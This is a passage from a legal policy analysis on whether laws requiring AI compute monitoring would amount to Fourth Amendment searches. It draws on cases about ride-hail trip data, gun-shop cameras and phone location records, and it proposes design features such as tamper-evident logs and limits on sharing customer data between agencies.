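Wheely argues that the commission can measure a driver's shift without knowing exactly where each passenger got out. The commission says drop-off locations help it check the records and investigate complaints. Wheely's argument is sensible but would probably fail under the lobster-boat decision, because it concerns how much data the city collects, not whether the city needs a warrant.

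The company's argument that Article 78 comes too late is stronger. It says a company can use the procedure only after refusing to report and facing penalties, while new reports keep falling due. Wheely did get a federal judge to hear its objections early, but filing a lawsuit doesn't by itself suspend the reports or the fines. A law on compute reports could avoid this dispute by letting a company go to court before its first report is due and suspending penalties until the judge rules.

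Wheely has appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting the company, and its *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026) listed the case as pending that month. The Cato Institute's *Wheely v. City of New York*, which also supports the company, compares the city's rules to ones Wheely faced in Moscow.

### When recording becomes a search

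California requires gun dealers to record video and sound in their shops 24 hours a day and keep the recordings for a year. The cameras must cover entrances, gun displays and sales counters. In *Richards v. Newsom*, the challengers argued that the state searched a shop as soon as the cameras started recording, even if no official ever reviewed the recordings.

The Ninth Circuit rejected that theory on August 27, 2026. It distinguished *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the government had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, because gun dealers install their own cameras. In the Supreme Court's cases on phone location data, the search took place when officials obtained the data, not when a company collected it. The Ninth Circuit also found that obeying the law did not turn dealers into government agents, since many already used cameras to deter thieves. Judge Kenneth Lee dissented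 from other parts of the decision but did not dispute this one.

Under the California law, officials generally need a warrant or court order to see the recordings. The exception is for inspectors who are already at a shop and want to check that the system meets the law's requirements. The court noted that the power to inspect the shop came from other statutes, which the challengers had not contested.

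The court added that the camera law would meet the *Burger* criteria even if it authorized inspections. The law limited who could inspect, which businesses and areas they could visit, what equipment they could examine and for what purpose. The court did not think the law had to limit inspections to business hours, because the guns are there all night. The *Burger* analysis was a fallback argument, but it would help a regulator seeking to check chip monitors in California at night.

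Lee thought California had gone too far. He believed a sign at the door warning of the recording would make people less willing to discuss politics in a gun shop, and that the audio would do little to help police catch thieves. He also read the law as letting officials enter a home-based dealer's house at any hour and listen to recordings for as long as they liked to test the system. The majority answered that the law allowed access only to check compliance, and that no official had inspected either of the home-based dealers in the case.

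The majority had the better reading of the law, but Lee identified a real risk. Inspectors who may check whether a recorder works will often be able to see the recordings. An AI law could reduce this risk by having inspectors run a small job of known size on the chips and see whether the monitor reported the right total. They would not need to open the developer's own logs.

### Keeping, sending and direct access

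The cases suggest sorting compute monitoring by how the government gets the data.

| What the law requires | Example for compute | Closest case | Is it a search? | How the government could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | A developer stores usage logs for a year | Gun shop cameras | Not until officials get access | Little difficulty until officials want the logs, then a subpoena or warrant |
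| Send records | A cloud company reports its largest customers every month | Hired-car trips | Probably, when officials receive private records | The exception, or a chance to object before any penalty |
| Give officials direct access | Chips report their use or location straight to a regulator | Lobster and charter boats | Probably, though Maine conceded the point | The exception, consent or a warrant |

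A duty to keep records would be the easiest to defend, and officials could later subpoena the logs without relying on the exception.

A developer could still alter its logs before officials asked for them. The law could require the developer to send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log. The regulator could then detect later changes, but not entries that were false from the start.

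Requiring reports from cloud companies would be harder to justify under the exception, because data centers aren't subject to licensing and detailed rules like those for Wheely's industry. Even if frontier developers became closely regulated, the cloud companies that rent chips to them might not be. Congress would be safer giving cloud companies an early chance to object than assuming a court would follow McMahon's ruling.

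Direct access would depend most on the exception, and frontier developers probably don't qualify for it under current law. If officials installed their own device on a developer's machines, the developer could also cite *Jones* and claim that the government had taken part of its property and owed it compensation. The Ninth Circuit rejected a takings claim from gun dealers partly because they owned the cameras and chose how to install them. An AI law should therefore let developers buy and install approved monitors themselves.

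Location checks on exported chips raise fewer of these problems, because the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreign companies' property abroad.

### Whose privacy does the exception reduce?

The exception rests partly on the idea that an owner chose to enter a heavily regulated trade. A tracker on a lobster boat mostly records where that owner goes while he is aboard. Trip records also show where passengers go, though they made no such choice. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a privacy group supporting Wheely, argues that the exception allows officials to inspect businesses, not to collect the locations of their customers.

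According to Wheely, McMahon relied partly on earlier decisions that taxi passengers have less privacy in their movements on public roads. That reasoning became harder to defend after the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to get phone location data from Google, starting with 19 people near the bank. The Court held that this was a search because people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location, even when a company stores the data and police want only a couple of hours of it. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

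*Chatrie* shows that customers can have their own privacy rights in a company's files. The company owner's choice of business is a poor reason to reduce those rights. *Chatrie* doesn't settle Wheely's case, because it concerned a criminal investigation and a phone that records its owner's position about every two minutes, while a trip record covers only the start and end of one ride.

Chatbot users could make a similar argument. The Supreme Court compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. Chatbot conversations fit that description well. *Every Phone Leaves a Trail*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that the Court's reasoning may eventually protect other revealing data that companies hold. A monitor that counted a chip's operations would not reveal any conversation, so users would have little reason to object.

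The strength of a cloud customer's privacy claim depends on what data is collected. The Supreme Court still treats bank records and lists of dialed phone numbers as less private than location data, and a report of how many chips a customer rented looks much like a bank record. The customer's model weights and training data are far more revealing. A reporting law that covered only names, dates and amounts of compute would therefore be easier to defend than one that let officials see what customers were running.

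Such a law could still raise a First Amendment problem. In August 2026, the Second Circuit struck down a New York City law that made food delivery apps give restaurants their customers' names, addresses and orders. Insurance Journal's *NYC Law on Sharing Food Delivery Apps' Data Unconstitutional, Appeals Court Rules* (2026) explains that the law compelled the companies to disclose information about their customers, not just about their own services. A cloud company could raise the same objection to compute reports. The government would answer that the reports went to a safety regulator rather than to other businesses. Lu's view that the government can usually require companies to disclose plain facts also favors reporting, but the delivery ruling makes the outcome less certain.

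A regulator could also share customers' data with other agencies. Wheely says in its appeal that the taxi commission admitted sharing trip data with other government authorities 42 times, 13 of them without a subpoena or warrant. Police or immigration officials might also find a regulator's records of cloud customers useful. A compute law should forbid the regulator to share customer records without a court order. Otherwise, other agencies could use the regulator to avoid getting a warrant.

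AI systems have no privacy rights under American law. If they ever gained such rights, an owner's decision to enter a closely regulated industry would be no reason to reduce them, since a model does not choose who trains it or what work it does. The government would have to justify monitoring by the danger the system posed, and it would need a much stronger reason to read a record of the system's private reasoning than to count the operations its chips performed.
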